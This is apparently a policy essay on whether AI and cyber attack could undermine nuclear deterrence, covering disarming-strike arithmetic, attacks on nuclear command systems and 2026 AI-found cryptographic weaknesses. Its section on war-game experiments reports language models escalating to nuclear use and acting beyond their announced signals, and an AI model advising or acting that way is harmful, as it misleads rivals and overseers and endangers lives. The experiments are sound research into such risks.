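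On the same figures, erosion and invention could each make the other more dangerous. If an AI breakthrough doubled the chance of war, it would raise the risk of breakdown from 3 to 6 per cent in the healthy world and from 12 to 24 per cent in the decayed one.

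## Could AI and cyber attack disarm a nuclear power?

A sudden AI breakthrough would most upset the nuclear balance if it let one country destroy or disable nearly all of another's nuclear weapons before their owner could use them. Fearon expects countermeasures to prevent this, while others fear that AI would outpace those countermeasures. On the public evidence, no country could be confident of disarming the United States or Russia today. A small arsenal such as North Korea's is much more vulnerable. The command system may be the most worrying weakness in any arsenal, because one failure there can affect many weapons.

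### Silos and the "new era of counterforce"

States protect their nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them, and having many of them. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their Belfer Center policy brief on the article, reports that better navigation and guidance raised the chance of a warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent in 2017.

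If an attacker aims two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and misses are independent, about 166 silos survive at the 1985 success rate and only 2 at the 2017 rate. The owner could launch its missiles before the warheads arrive, but it would then have to trust its warning system completely. It could also put more of its weapons on trucks and submarines.

Lieber and Press accepted that finding mobile forces remained a major challenge, though they thought hiding was becoming harder. They thought a country could still deploy its weapons so that they would survive an attack. They expected the gap to widen between the strongest powers, which can afford such protection, and weaker ones. Most controversially, they argued that an arms control treaty that cuts only nuclear weapons gives an attacker fewer targets, while the conventional missiles, sensors and cyber tools that threaten those targets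 keep improving.

### How likely is a perfect strike?

If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each weapon in an arsenal of 200, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, ten weapons survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. For an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.65 per cent per weapon. The assumed numbers here and in the calculations below are illustrative.

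A government would probably want much better than even odds of escaping retaliation. The declining state in the earlier example would attack only if it was more than 96 per cent confident of doing so. Against 200 weapons, that means an attempt to destroy any one weapon can fail only about once in 4,900 times. The attacker must find, track, reach and destroy each weapon, and if each of these four steps works 99 per cent of the time, all four succeed together only 96 per cent of the time.

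The size of the arsenal makes a large difference:

| Separate targets | Average survivors if each has a 95% chance of destruction | Chance that none survives | Success rate needed for an even chance of destroying all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 36% | 0.966 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 8% | 0.986 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.004% | 0.9965 |
| 600 | 30 | less than one in a trillion | 0.9988 |

In a disarming strike, a missile with ten warheads counts as one target, and so does a submarine with all its missiles. Building more launchers is therefore a simple countermeasure, though states may also have other reasons to build them. China's arsenal is growing fast, and disarming it would become much harder if China put its new warheads on separate launchers rather than adding them to existing missiles, which would leave the number of targets unchanged.

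*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023) describes the view of optimists who think that even a small chance of retaliation deters. For them, a 64 per cent chance of being hit by at least one of 20 weapons would rule out a first strike, and so would a 10 per cent chance.

### Mobile missiles

To destroy a mobile missile, an attacker has to find its launcher, tell it apart from other vehicles and decoys, and know where it is when the attacking weapon lands. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. By 2017, according to the Belfer Center brief, the United States had better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and could collect many more kinds of signal.

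AI helps mainly by sorting and combining this information. Suppose 100 launchers are hidden among 100,000 similar lorries. Software that examines radar images recognises 99 per cent of the launchers but mistakes one lorry in 100 for a launcher. It flags 99 launchers and about 1,000 lorries, so only 9 per cent of its alarms are correct. If the attacker adds a second, independent source with the same error rates, such as radio signals, and counts only vehicles that both sources flag, false alarms fall to about 10 and 91 per cent of alarms are correct.

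This is a large improvement, and a person could not do the same work by looking through millions of images. But because each launcher now has to be identified in both sources, the attacker misses two of the 100 on average instead of one. The owner can also build decoys that look like launchers and emit similar signals, which would be mistaken for launchers in both sources.

A mobile missile launcher keeps moving after the attacker finds it. At 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of a long-range missile. If one warhead destroys launchers within 5 kilometres, the attacker needs more than 16 warheads to cover the whole area. If the delay between detection and impact falls to ten minutes, four are enough. Faster processing by AI therefore helps a good deal only if the weapon is already close or can change course in flight.

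Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, thinks both fixed and mobile launch sites could become easier to target now that armed forces pool data from nuclear and conventional sensors and analyse it with AI. The owner can respond by keeping launchers in tunnels, forbidding radio transmissions, moving launchers when few satellites are overhead, or jamming the satellites. However, a launcher in a tunnel has known exits, and crews who never transmit are harder to command. Estimating whether an attack could disarm a rival requires knowing what share of its launchers the attacker can follow at any moment, and governments do not publish that figure.

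### Submarines

Sound is the main clue to a submarine's position. A steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but sensors can detect this only at short range. AI can pick a faint, regular pattern out of ocean noise. It can also combine readings from many sensors when each reading is too weak to be convincing alone, but it cannot recover a sound that no sensor recorded.

The size of the ocean is the submarine's best protection. Suppose a submarine patrols 10 million square kilometres and a sensor can detect it 10 kilometres away. Covering the whole area takes at least 32,000 sensors. If AI doubles the detection range, the minimum falls to 8,000. If engineers then make the submarine quiet enough to halve the range, it returns to 32,000. Better detection and quieter submarines both have large effects, so a forecast based only on better detection is likely to mislead.

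An attacker can avoid searching the ocean by following each submarine from its port. According to the Belfer Center brief, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during periods of the Cold War. Lieber and Press cite this to show that no way of basing weapons is inherently safe. But those Soviet submarines were noisy, so their history is weak evidence about quieter ones. Snyder and Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for extending their claim to American missile submarines. The objection seems fair, but it leaves open whether other countries' submarines are as safe as American ones.

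Navies have few missile submarines, so numbers protect them less than they protect land-based missiles. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines has a 60 per cent chance of finding them all. Britain usually has only one missile submarine on patrol, so the same attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of finding Britain's whole force at sea. Submarines deter because each one is very hard to find, so a technology that made them easier to find would matter more than one that located a few more missile-carrying trucks.

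### Missile defence

A disarming strike does not have to destroy every weapon if missile defences can intercept the rest. The defender has to detect a launch, track the missile and tell real warheads from decoys, which is difficult because a light balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead in space. AI could help by comparing small differences in heat and movement, and by assigning interceptors more quickly. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, considered it almost impossible to intercept every warhead, even with modern defences.

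A defence that stops each missile 80 per cent of the time would let through about 40 of the 200 missiles in a full attack. If its owner struck first and destroyed 95 per cent of those missiles, only about two would get through on average, and there would be a 13 per cent chance that none did. An imperfect defence is therefore much more useful to a country that strikes first, which is why rivals find it threatening even when its owner calls it purely defensive.

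The owner of the surviving missiles can cheaply counter the defence with multiple warheads or decoys. If each missile releases three warheads and the defence has to stop each one separately, the attacker's chance of avoiding a hit falls from 13 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Decoys have a similar effect and pose a further danger to the attacker, because if the defence's software mistakes a new kind of decoy for a warhead, it will probably do so every time.

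### When one failure affects every weapon

So far the calculations have treated the destruction of each weapon as independent of the others. If an entire strike instead relies on one tracking system, which works perfectly 95 per cent of the time and otherwise fails completely, each weapon still has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, and ten still survive on average. But the chance of destroying all 200 rises from 0.004 per cent to 95 per cent. The attacker has a 5 per cent chance of facing the whole arsenal, a risk that would still have been too high for the declining state in the earlier example.

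The nuclear command system (NC3) creates a similar link between weapons on the defender's side. The original attack, in which each launcher's chance of survival is independent, almost always leaves some survivors. If a cyber attack also has a 10 per cent chance of keeping launch orders from all of them, the chance that the defender cannot retaliate rises from about one in 28,500 to one in ten. Improving the tracking of individual launchers from 95 to 98 per cent would have a much smaller effect, which explains why strategists worry so much about cyber attack on NC3.

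A cyber attack that blocked launch orders would leave the weapons intact, so it would have to prevent their use until other forces had found and destroyed them. Gartzke and Lindsay discuss CANOPY WING, a secret American Cold War programme described in documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. It reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to imitate commanders' voices by computer. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone seriously planned to do this without also destroying the Soviet missiles, because the Soviet Union would have expected an attack and would eventually have restored contact with its forces.

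Even if it blocked every order, crews with advance instructions, such as the letters on British submarines, might still retaliate.

### Why nuclear command is hard to attack

Nuclear command systems are hard to reach over the internet because much of the equipment is old, uses unfamiliar software and has few links to other networks. An attacker might need physical access to a cable or a particular radio link. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (2019) says that most nuclear powers have some ability to penetrate a rival's NC3, but stresses that remote access is difficult to gain in practice.

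Old equipment has drawbacks as well as benefits. Old parts break down, and Gartzke and Lindsay list antiquated equipment as a source of vulnerability. They cite a 2015 American audit that found "known capability gaps or deficiencies" in NC3. They also argue that if faulty parts can cause false alarms by accident, an enemy might be able to cause them on purpose, though it would first have to solve many intelligence and planning problems.

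Redundancy gives stronger protection. If an order can travel by five independent routes and an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all five is about 3 per cent. But if engineers modernise the system and install the same software on every route, a single flaw could disable them all. A 10 per cent chance of finding and using such a flaw would raise the attacker's overall chance of stopping the order to about 13 per cent. The modernised system might therefore be faster and more reliable in peacetime but easier to disable in a war.

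Schneider uses network theory to explain which parts matter most. A network with many small parts and many routes between them, such as the internet, keeps working after losing many of its parts. A network built around a few hubs is faster and easier to control, but losing one hub can cripple it. Digital technology has made the sensors in warning systems more numerous and varied, so an attack on one does little. But it has also made the few processing centres that receive their data more valuable targets.

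Schneider describes the command centres from which leaders send orders as the hardest targets for a cyber attack and the most dangerous. States deliberately keep them few so that a rogue officer cannot start a war, and accept that this leaves some fragility. She thinks a hidden flaw affecting many weapons at once, for example through a shared electronic component, would create an even greater temptation to strike first. Planting one would take years and be extraordinarily difficult.

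Schneider also finds a trade-off in the usual advice to separate nuclear networks from conventional ones. Separation makes an attacker less likely to hit a nuclear system by mistake, which is the danger of entanglement. But it also makes an attacker who wants to disable nuclear weapons more certain of its target. In her scheme, the safest design has separate networks, many small parts and many routes, but it is also the most expensive and least efficient.

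Schneider reviews studies of real incidents, war games and surveys, and finds some reassurance in them, since they show little evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. However, few if any real incidents involved an attack on nuclear command during a confrontation, so this record is a poor guide to what such an attack would do.

### An advantage that has to stay secret

A government can show a rival its nuclear missiles without making them much less dangerous. During the Cold War the Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases. This openness helped both sides agree on how much damage a war would do. Revealing a cyber operation, however, can make it ineffective, because the victim can then repair the flaw it exploits. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, took years and hundreds of millions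 of dollars to develop, and its targets could block it within weeks of its discovery.

Gartzke and Lindsay base their central argument on this contrast. A state that has secretly disabled its rival's NC3 cannot use this to deter the rival, because a convincing threat would reveal what to fix. The advantage is useful only if war comes. The two governments have different beliefs about the balance of power, and neither can correct the other.

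Imagine that A and B are in a crisis over an island. B thinks it is 95 per cent certain to be able to retaliate, so it refuses to give way and expects A to be sensible. A has broken into B's command system and puts B's chance of retaliating at 20 per cent, so it refuses too. If both had accepted either number, one of them would probably have backed down. Gartzke and Lindsay set out how the result depends on whether there really is an intrusion and on what the target discovers:

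| What the target discovers | No intrusion | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| An apparent intrusion that it cannot repair | The rival can bluff, or the target may use its weapons for fear of losing them | The rival can extract concessions, or the target may use its weapons for fear of losing them |
| An apparent intrusion that it repairs | Suspicion and hostility grow | Suspicion and hostility grow |

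Most writers on the subject worry about the middle row, in which a frightened government rushes to launch. Gartzke and Lindsay consider the undiscovered intrusion more insidious. They think it is most likely when a strong cyber power faces a much weaker nuclear state, as the United States does with North Korea. Overall, they judge that cyber attack on NC3 slightly increases a risk that was already tiny.

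Exposure does not always ruin the advantage. An attacker may have hidden software where the victim cannot remove it in time, or may have several ways in. During the Cold War, the United States also let Moscow know that it could sink Soviet missile submarines, but did not reveal exactly how. Such hints would reduce the difference between the two sides' beliefs, though a rival might dismiss them as a bluff.

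Another objection is that A could never be sure its attack would work. Winter-Levy and Lalwani emphasise this uncertainty, and it is a strong reason to doubt that A would plan a first strike. But A needs less confidence to stand firm in a crisis than to start a nuclear war. An intrusion that A would never rely on for a first strike might still make it a little too unwilling to back down, and B would not know why.

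### What changed in 2026

In 2026 AI became much better at finding weaknesses in computer systems and in the mathematics that protects them. On 27 August more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The following week OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached what the company calls a "critical" level of cyber ability. The company planned to limit the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

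The advances in cryptography are more relevant to nuclear command, because cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a submarine crew check that an order is genuine. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes two results that researchers obtained with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. They significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, and found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in operation.

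On 2 December, three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the government's most sensitive classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) also quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

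A day later Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as seeing "no immediate threat". He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security". That reassurance does not extend to nuclear command, which is part of that domain.

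Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and brought forward the migration of their own systems to the first half of 2027. They also noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

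None of this is evidence that anyone has penetrated a nuclear command system. The announcements do not show that NC3 relies on the weakened algorithms, and breaking a cipher would not by itself give an attacker access to an isolated network. But the discoveries weaken one argument for confidence in NC3, that nobody is known to have broken into it. Cryptographers trust an algorithm because it has survived many attempts to break it, and these had survived the best human attempts for years. NC3's record may likewise be partly due to the limits of past attackers.

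Fixing weaknesses also takes much longer than finding them. An executive order from June gives American agencies until 2035 to finish moving to quantum-resistant cryptography, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to finish by the end of 2030. The NSA warned that organisations may later have to replace equipment they buy without the new protection. There is also some doubt about the replacement methods. In separate work published days before the joint statement, Anthropic described a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, on which some of the new standards depend. The attack had no practical consequences, but the company said it lowered long-term confidence in part of the field.

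The US government received the disclosures first, and the British government learned of them through classified channels. China and Russia know from public announcements that the United States has learned of a serious weakness, but not what it is. Even if American agencies use the knowledge only for defence, China and Russia cannot confirm this. The two sides' beliefs could therefore diverge much as Gartzke and Lindsay feared, without any attack on NC3.

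### Evidence that would settle the question

To judge whether a disarming strike could work, an analyst would need to know how often the attacker can follow real mobile launchers for days while their crews try to hide. They would also need similar records for submarines, and results from missile defence tests against large salvos with unfamiliar decoys. For nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the best evidence would come from experts authorised to attack the whole working system, who tried to stop an order or insert a false warning. All this evidence would have to show whether failures happen separately or together, because an average success rate does not show this.

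Even with full access, an attacker would struggle to establish the success rates that a first strike requires. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at least 0.9965, it would need about 865 independent trials without a failure. A navy could follow submarines hundreds of times in peacetime, but it could not practise the whole strike. AI can simulate millions of attacks and reveal many mistakes in the plan, but the simulations are limited by what their programmers know about the rival's forces.

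Governments have reasons to hide nearly all of this evidence. An attacker that published its tracking record would help its rival evade tracking, and a defender that published its weaknesses would invite attack. Claims of strength are also hard to trust, because a state with a vulnerable arsenal has a motive to call it safe. Outsiders can watch for indirect signs, such as a sudden increase in the number of launchers, more frequent submarine patrols or wider authority for local commanders, but a government that only feared a breakthrough would take the same steps as one that had discovered a weakness.

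## Does AI advice make escalation more likely?

Even if no country can disarm a major nuclear power, AI could make nuclear war more likely by giving leaders bad advice in a crisis. Researchers have studied this mainly by putting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into simulated crises and recording what they choose. The models often escalate, but small changes to the instructions can greatly change the results. No known experiment has measured whether AI advice makes experienced officials more likely to escalate.

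### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each play a game with eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. The game began with peace, an invasion or a cyber attack, and each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear choices were rare.

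Those outliers strongly affected a model's average score because a nuclear attack scored 60, while steps such as opening peace talks scored −2. One nuclear attack therefore offset 30 such steps.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared AI models with national security experts as players in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. According to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), the models in that study could respond more aggressively than the experts, and their responses shifted when the scenario changed. Because the models were players rather than advisers, *Human vs. Machine* could not show whether a model's advice would have changed an expert's decision.

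### Payne's nuclear crisis game

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On each turn, both models assess the situation and forecast the rival's next move. Each then announces an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and separately chooses an action. The action need not match the signal. The 30 possible actions run from surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. The side that escalates further gains territory, and a lead of five points wins the game. Nuclear-level actions carry a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which raises the action by one to three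 steps. The rival sees the result but does not learn that it was unintended.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached level 450, a nuclear strike on a military target. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached level 850, a threat to destroy major cities.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its games in which it reached level 450 or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
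| Share in which it reached level 850 or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Share in which it reached full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Share of actions that matched its signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Share of actions that went further than its signal | 18% | 24% | 10% |

On most turns, the models did not choose to use nuclear weapons. Payne's appendix lists 28 choices at level 450 or above made before the last turn of a game. Even if both sides had also gone that high on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 658 choices, or 11 per cent. The share of games also includes threats at levels 850 and 950, and actions that passed 450 only because of an accident.

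Full strategic nuclear war happened three times. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario whose instructions warned that failing to strike first "means certain destruction". GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing levels 950 and 725.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Nine games had no deadline, only a maximum of 40 turns, while twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its median peak escalation level per game rose from 175 to 900, and the share of games in which it reached level 450 rose from 17 to 100 per cent. Before one nuclear strike it wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude's peak levels hardly changed, but it won all six of its games without a deadline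 and only two of six with one. In Leo Keay's simulations for RUSI, models also turned to nuclear weapons when they faced defeat.

Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines were also the ones about an imminent attack, the survival of the regime or a winner-takes-all contest. He reports that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when he did not enforce a deadline, which suggests the deadline mattered, but he gives no figures for those games.

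Claude's signals were reliable mainly when little was at stake. Its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time below level 200, but between levels 200 and 500 they went further than announced 70 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had announced. In one game it signalled level 350 and acted at level 80, then on the next turn both signalled and chose level 725. An accident turned that move into full nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. According to Payne's description, a rival saw each signal only on the following turn, so signals could build a reputation but could not serve as timely warnings.

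No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, and none signalled to its rival that an accident had been unintended, although the instructions prompted them to consider doing so. After a move at level 450 or above, the other side de-escalated only 14 or 18 per cent of the time (Payne gives both figures). The rules partly explain this. The score counts territory but not lives or cities, so a model that backs down loses territory, while one that fights on loses only military forces. Real leaders would have much stronger reasons to stop, because they would also face the loss of lives and cities.

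### Models as advisers

Jensen and colleagues asked models to recommend a decision to a government, which is closer to how officials might use them. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states and picked one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

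The scenarios have no right answers. The main measure is how often a model picks a nuclear threat or nuclear use, with each scenario weighted equally. Choosing at random would give 40 per cent. The models ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both from Chinese developers. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude never recommended it. But Gemini also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, at 58 per cent.

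The answers were unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An official who asked once could therefore receive a nuclear recommendation that a second attempt would not have produced. Averaged across models, the nuclear options also made up a larger share of recommendations to North Korea (31 per cent) than to Pakistan (20 per cent) or the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states rely more than others on early nuclear threats.

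Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the nuclear share significantly for three of the eight models. The largest increase was 8 percentage points, for DeepSeek.

Even if an AI model rarely recommends nuclear use in any one answer, the risk can add up over a long crisis. If each of two sides made 16 independent decisions, about as many as in Payne's average game, a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at each decision would lead to nuclear use in about 48 per cent of crises. Real crises probably contain far fewer moments when nuclear use is a serious option, and leaders can reject the advice.

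### How wording changes the result

GPT-5.2's advice varied widely across three of these experiments. It recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its escalation answers in the benchmark, and it was usually restrained in Payne's games without deadlines. But Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that it launched a nuclear attack in at least 93 per cent of runs. In Touchent's game, the opponent has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate, launching guarantees victory, and the instructions tell the model that its leadership expects it to win. The result shows what some models do when a nuclear attack has no downside for the attacker, which is very different from a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

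Touchent also found that language affected whether some models launched. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs with English instructions and in none with Japanese ones. With English instructions, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when also told to write its analysis in English, and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, regardless of language.

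Elbaum and Panter used this sensitivity to reduce escalation when they reran part of Rivera's game with a small model from the French company Mistral. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to consider ways to de-escalate cut the model's average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions from all ten runs. Lowering the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

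Their experiment shows that a simple precaution can work, at least for one small model. But an official could just as easily make a model more aggressive, perhaps without meaning to, by asking how to win before a deadline. The experiment also did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims. A model that always recommended surrender would have scored very well, so the calmer advice was not necessarily better.

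### Are automated threats more convincing?

AI could also encourage escalation by making nuclear threats more useful. A leader who threatens a nuclear-armed opponent may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. Handing the decision to a computer programmed to launch makes the threat more believable because the leader gives up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

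In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea on 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024, and 117 British members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to attack its forces with missiles or strike aircraft. Everyone read a vague warning first, then an explicit nuclear threat that either left the decision to Vladimir Putin or said that an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public saw one version of the explicit threat, while MPs saw both in random order.

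In the first public survey, respondents put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent when Putin kept control. The second survey left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

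MPs put the chance of an attack at about 39 per cent whether or not the threat was automated, so automation did not make the threat more credible to them. They were still about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying an automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Their later article for War on the Rocks, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), reports that automated threats were more credible but does not separate MPs from the public.

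These results give governments some reason to automate, despite the pledges of human control. The incentive is probably weaker in practice, because respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, whereas a real government might suspect a bluff. If that government defied the threat and the system was in fact on, it could start a nuclear war that neither side wanted.

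### What carries over to a real crisis

A high rate of nuclear use by AI models in a war game is hard to interpret unless people have played the same game. The models in these games had nothing to lose, and Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Human players in a war game do not risk their lives either, and they sometimes use nuclear weapons too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could exploit a cyber weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack.

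A government would also be unlikely to use an ordinary chatbot to brief a president. It would add its own instructions, documents, tools and checks, which could make the system behave very differently. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each configured system separately. However, staff can use a general-purpose model without any of this preparation. The analyst whose chatbot report nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship did this.

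Results also go out of date quickly. Payne expected newer versions to replace the three models he tested soon, and they have. The old results cannot show whether the new models are more or less restrained.

These objections weaken any claim that a particular model would start a war, but its advice could still be dangerous, because an adviser can influence a decision without any power to launch. Suppose a leader acting alone would escalate in 5 per cent of serious crises, while an AI adviser recommends escalation in 15 per cent. If the leader simply follows the AI in 30 per cent of crises and otherwise decides as before, the rate of escalation rises to 8 per cent. If the AI recommends escalation in only 2 per cent, the rate falls to about 4 per cent. The effect of advice therefore depends on how often the AI recommends escalation, how often the leader would escalate alone, and how often the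 leader follows the AI. The experiments with models measure only the first of these.

### The missing experiment

A decisive study would compare the crisis decisions that experienced officials make with and without advice from current AI, under time pressure and with a known error rate in the advice. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models decide together, but there is no known published study of this kind with officials. Governments may have run such exercises in secret.

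Existing research on advice covers much easier decisions than whether to escalate a conflict. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an online experiment with 572 participants, some of whom had to decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. They discussed the choice with an AI model, another person or nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither AI nor human advice changed what they did. Officials might also ignore an AI adviser they praise, or follow one they distrust when they have only minutes to decide. Researchers would therefore have to record decisions as well as opinions.

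To know the error rate, the researchers would need scenarios with a hidden fact, such as whether a reported missile launch is real. They could then make the AI wrong in, say, one case in ten and compare what officials do after good and bad advice. A third group should receive advice from human experts, since a leader without AI would still have advisers. Some officials should have ten minutes and others a day, to show whether extra time helps them catch errors.

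Finding enough participants would be difficult. If advice raised the rate of escalation from 10 to 20 per cent, researchers would need about 200 officials in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Giving each official several scenarios would reduce that number, but officials who notice one planted error may start checking the advice more carefully than they would in a real crisis.

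## Is AI progress fast and uneven enough to provoke a preventive attack?

A government has a motive for preventive attack only if it expects to lose a lot of power soon. Whether AI could cause such a loss depends on how fast the best AI improves, how far its owner is ahead of rivals, and how quickly armed forces can turn better AI into military strength. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the best AI is improving very fast, that its owner leads by months rather than years, and that armed forces are slow to turn it into military strength except where software alone is enough. These conditions make covert sabotage between the United States and China plausible. An open attack on either country's AI projects is much less likely, because both can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

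### How fast AI is improving

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI, measures progress by "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the horizon on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

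The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the times people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

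AI models are weaker at tasks whose results can't be checked automatically, which include much of military strategy. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths on METR's measure are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Naam converted the METR figures from a different index of benchmark scores, so the true ratios are uncertain. But even a much smaller gap would mean that benchmark trends overstate what AI can do unaided in ordinary research.

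### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

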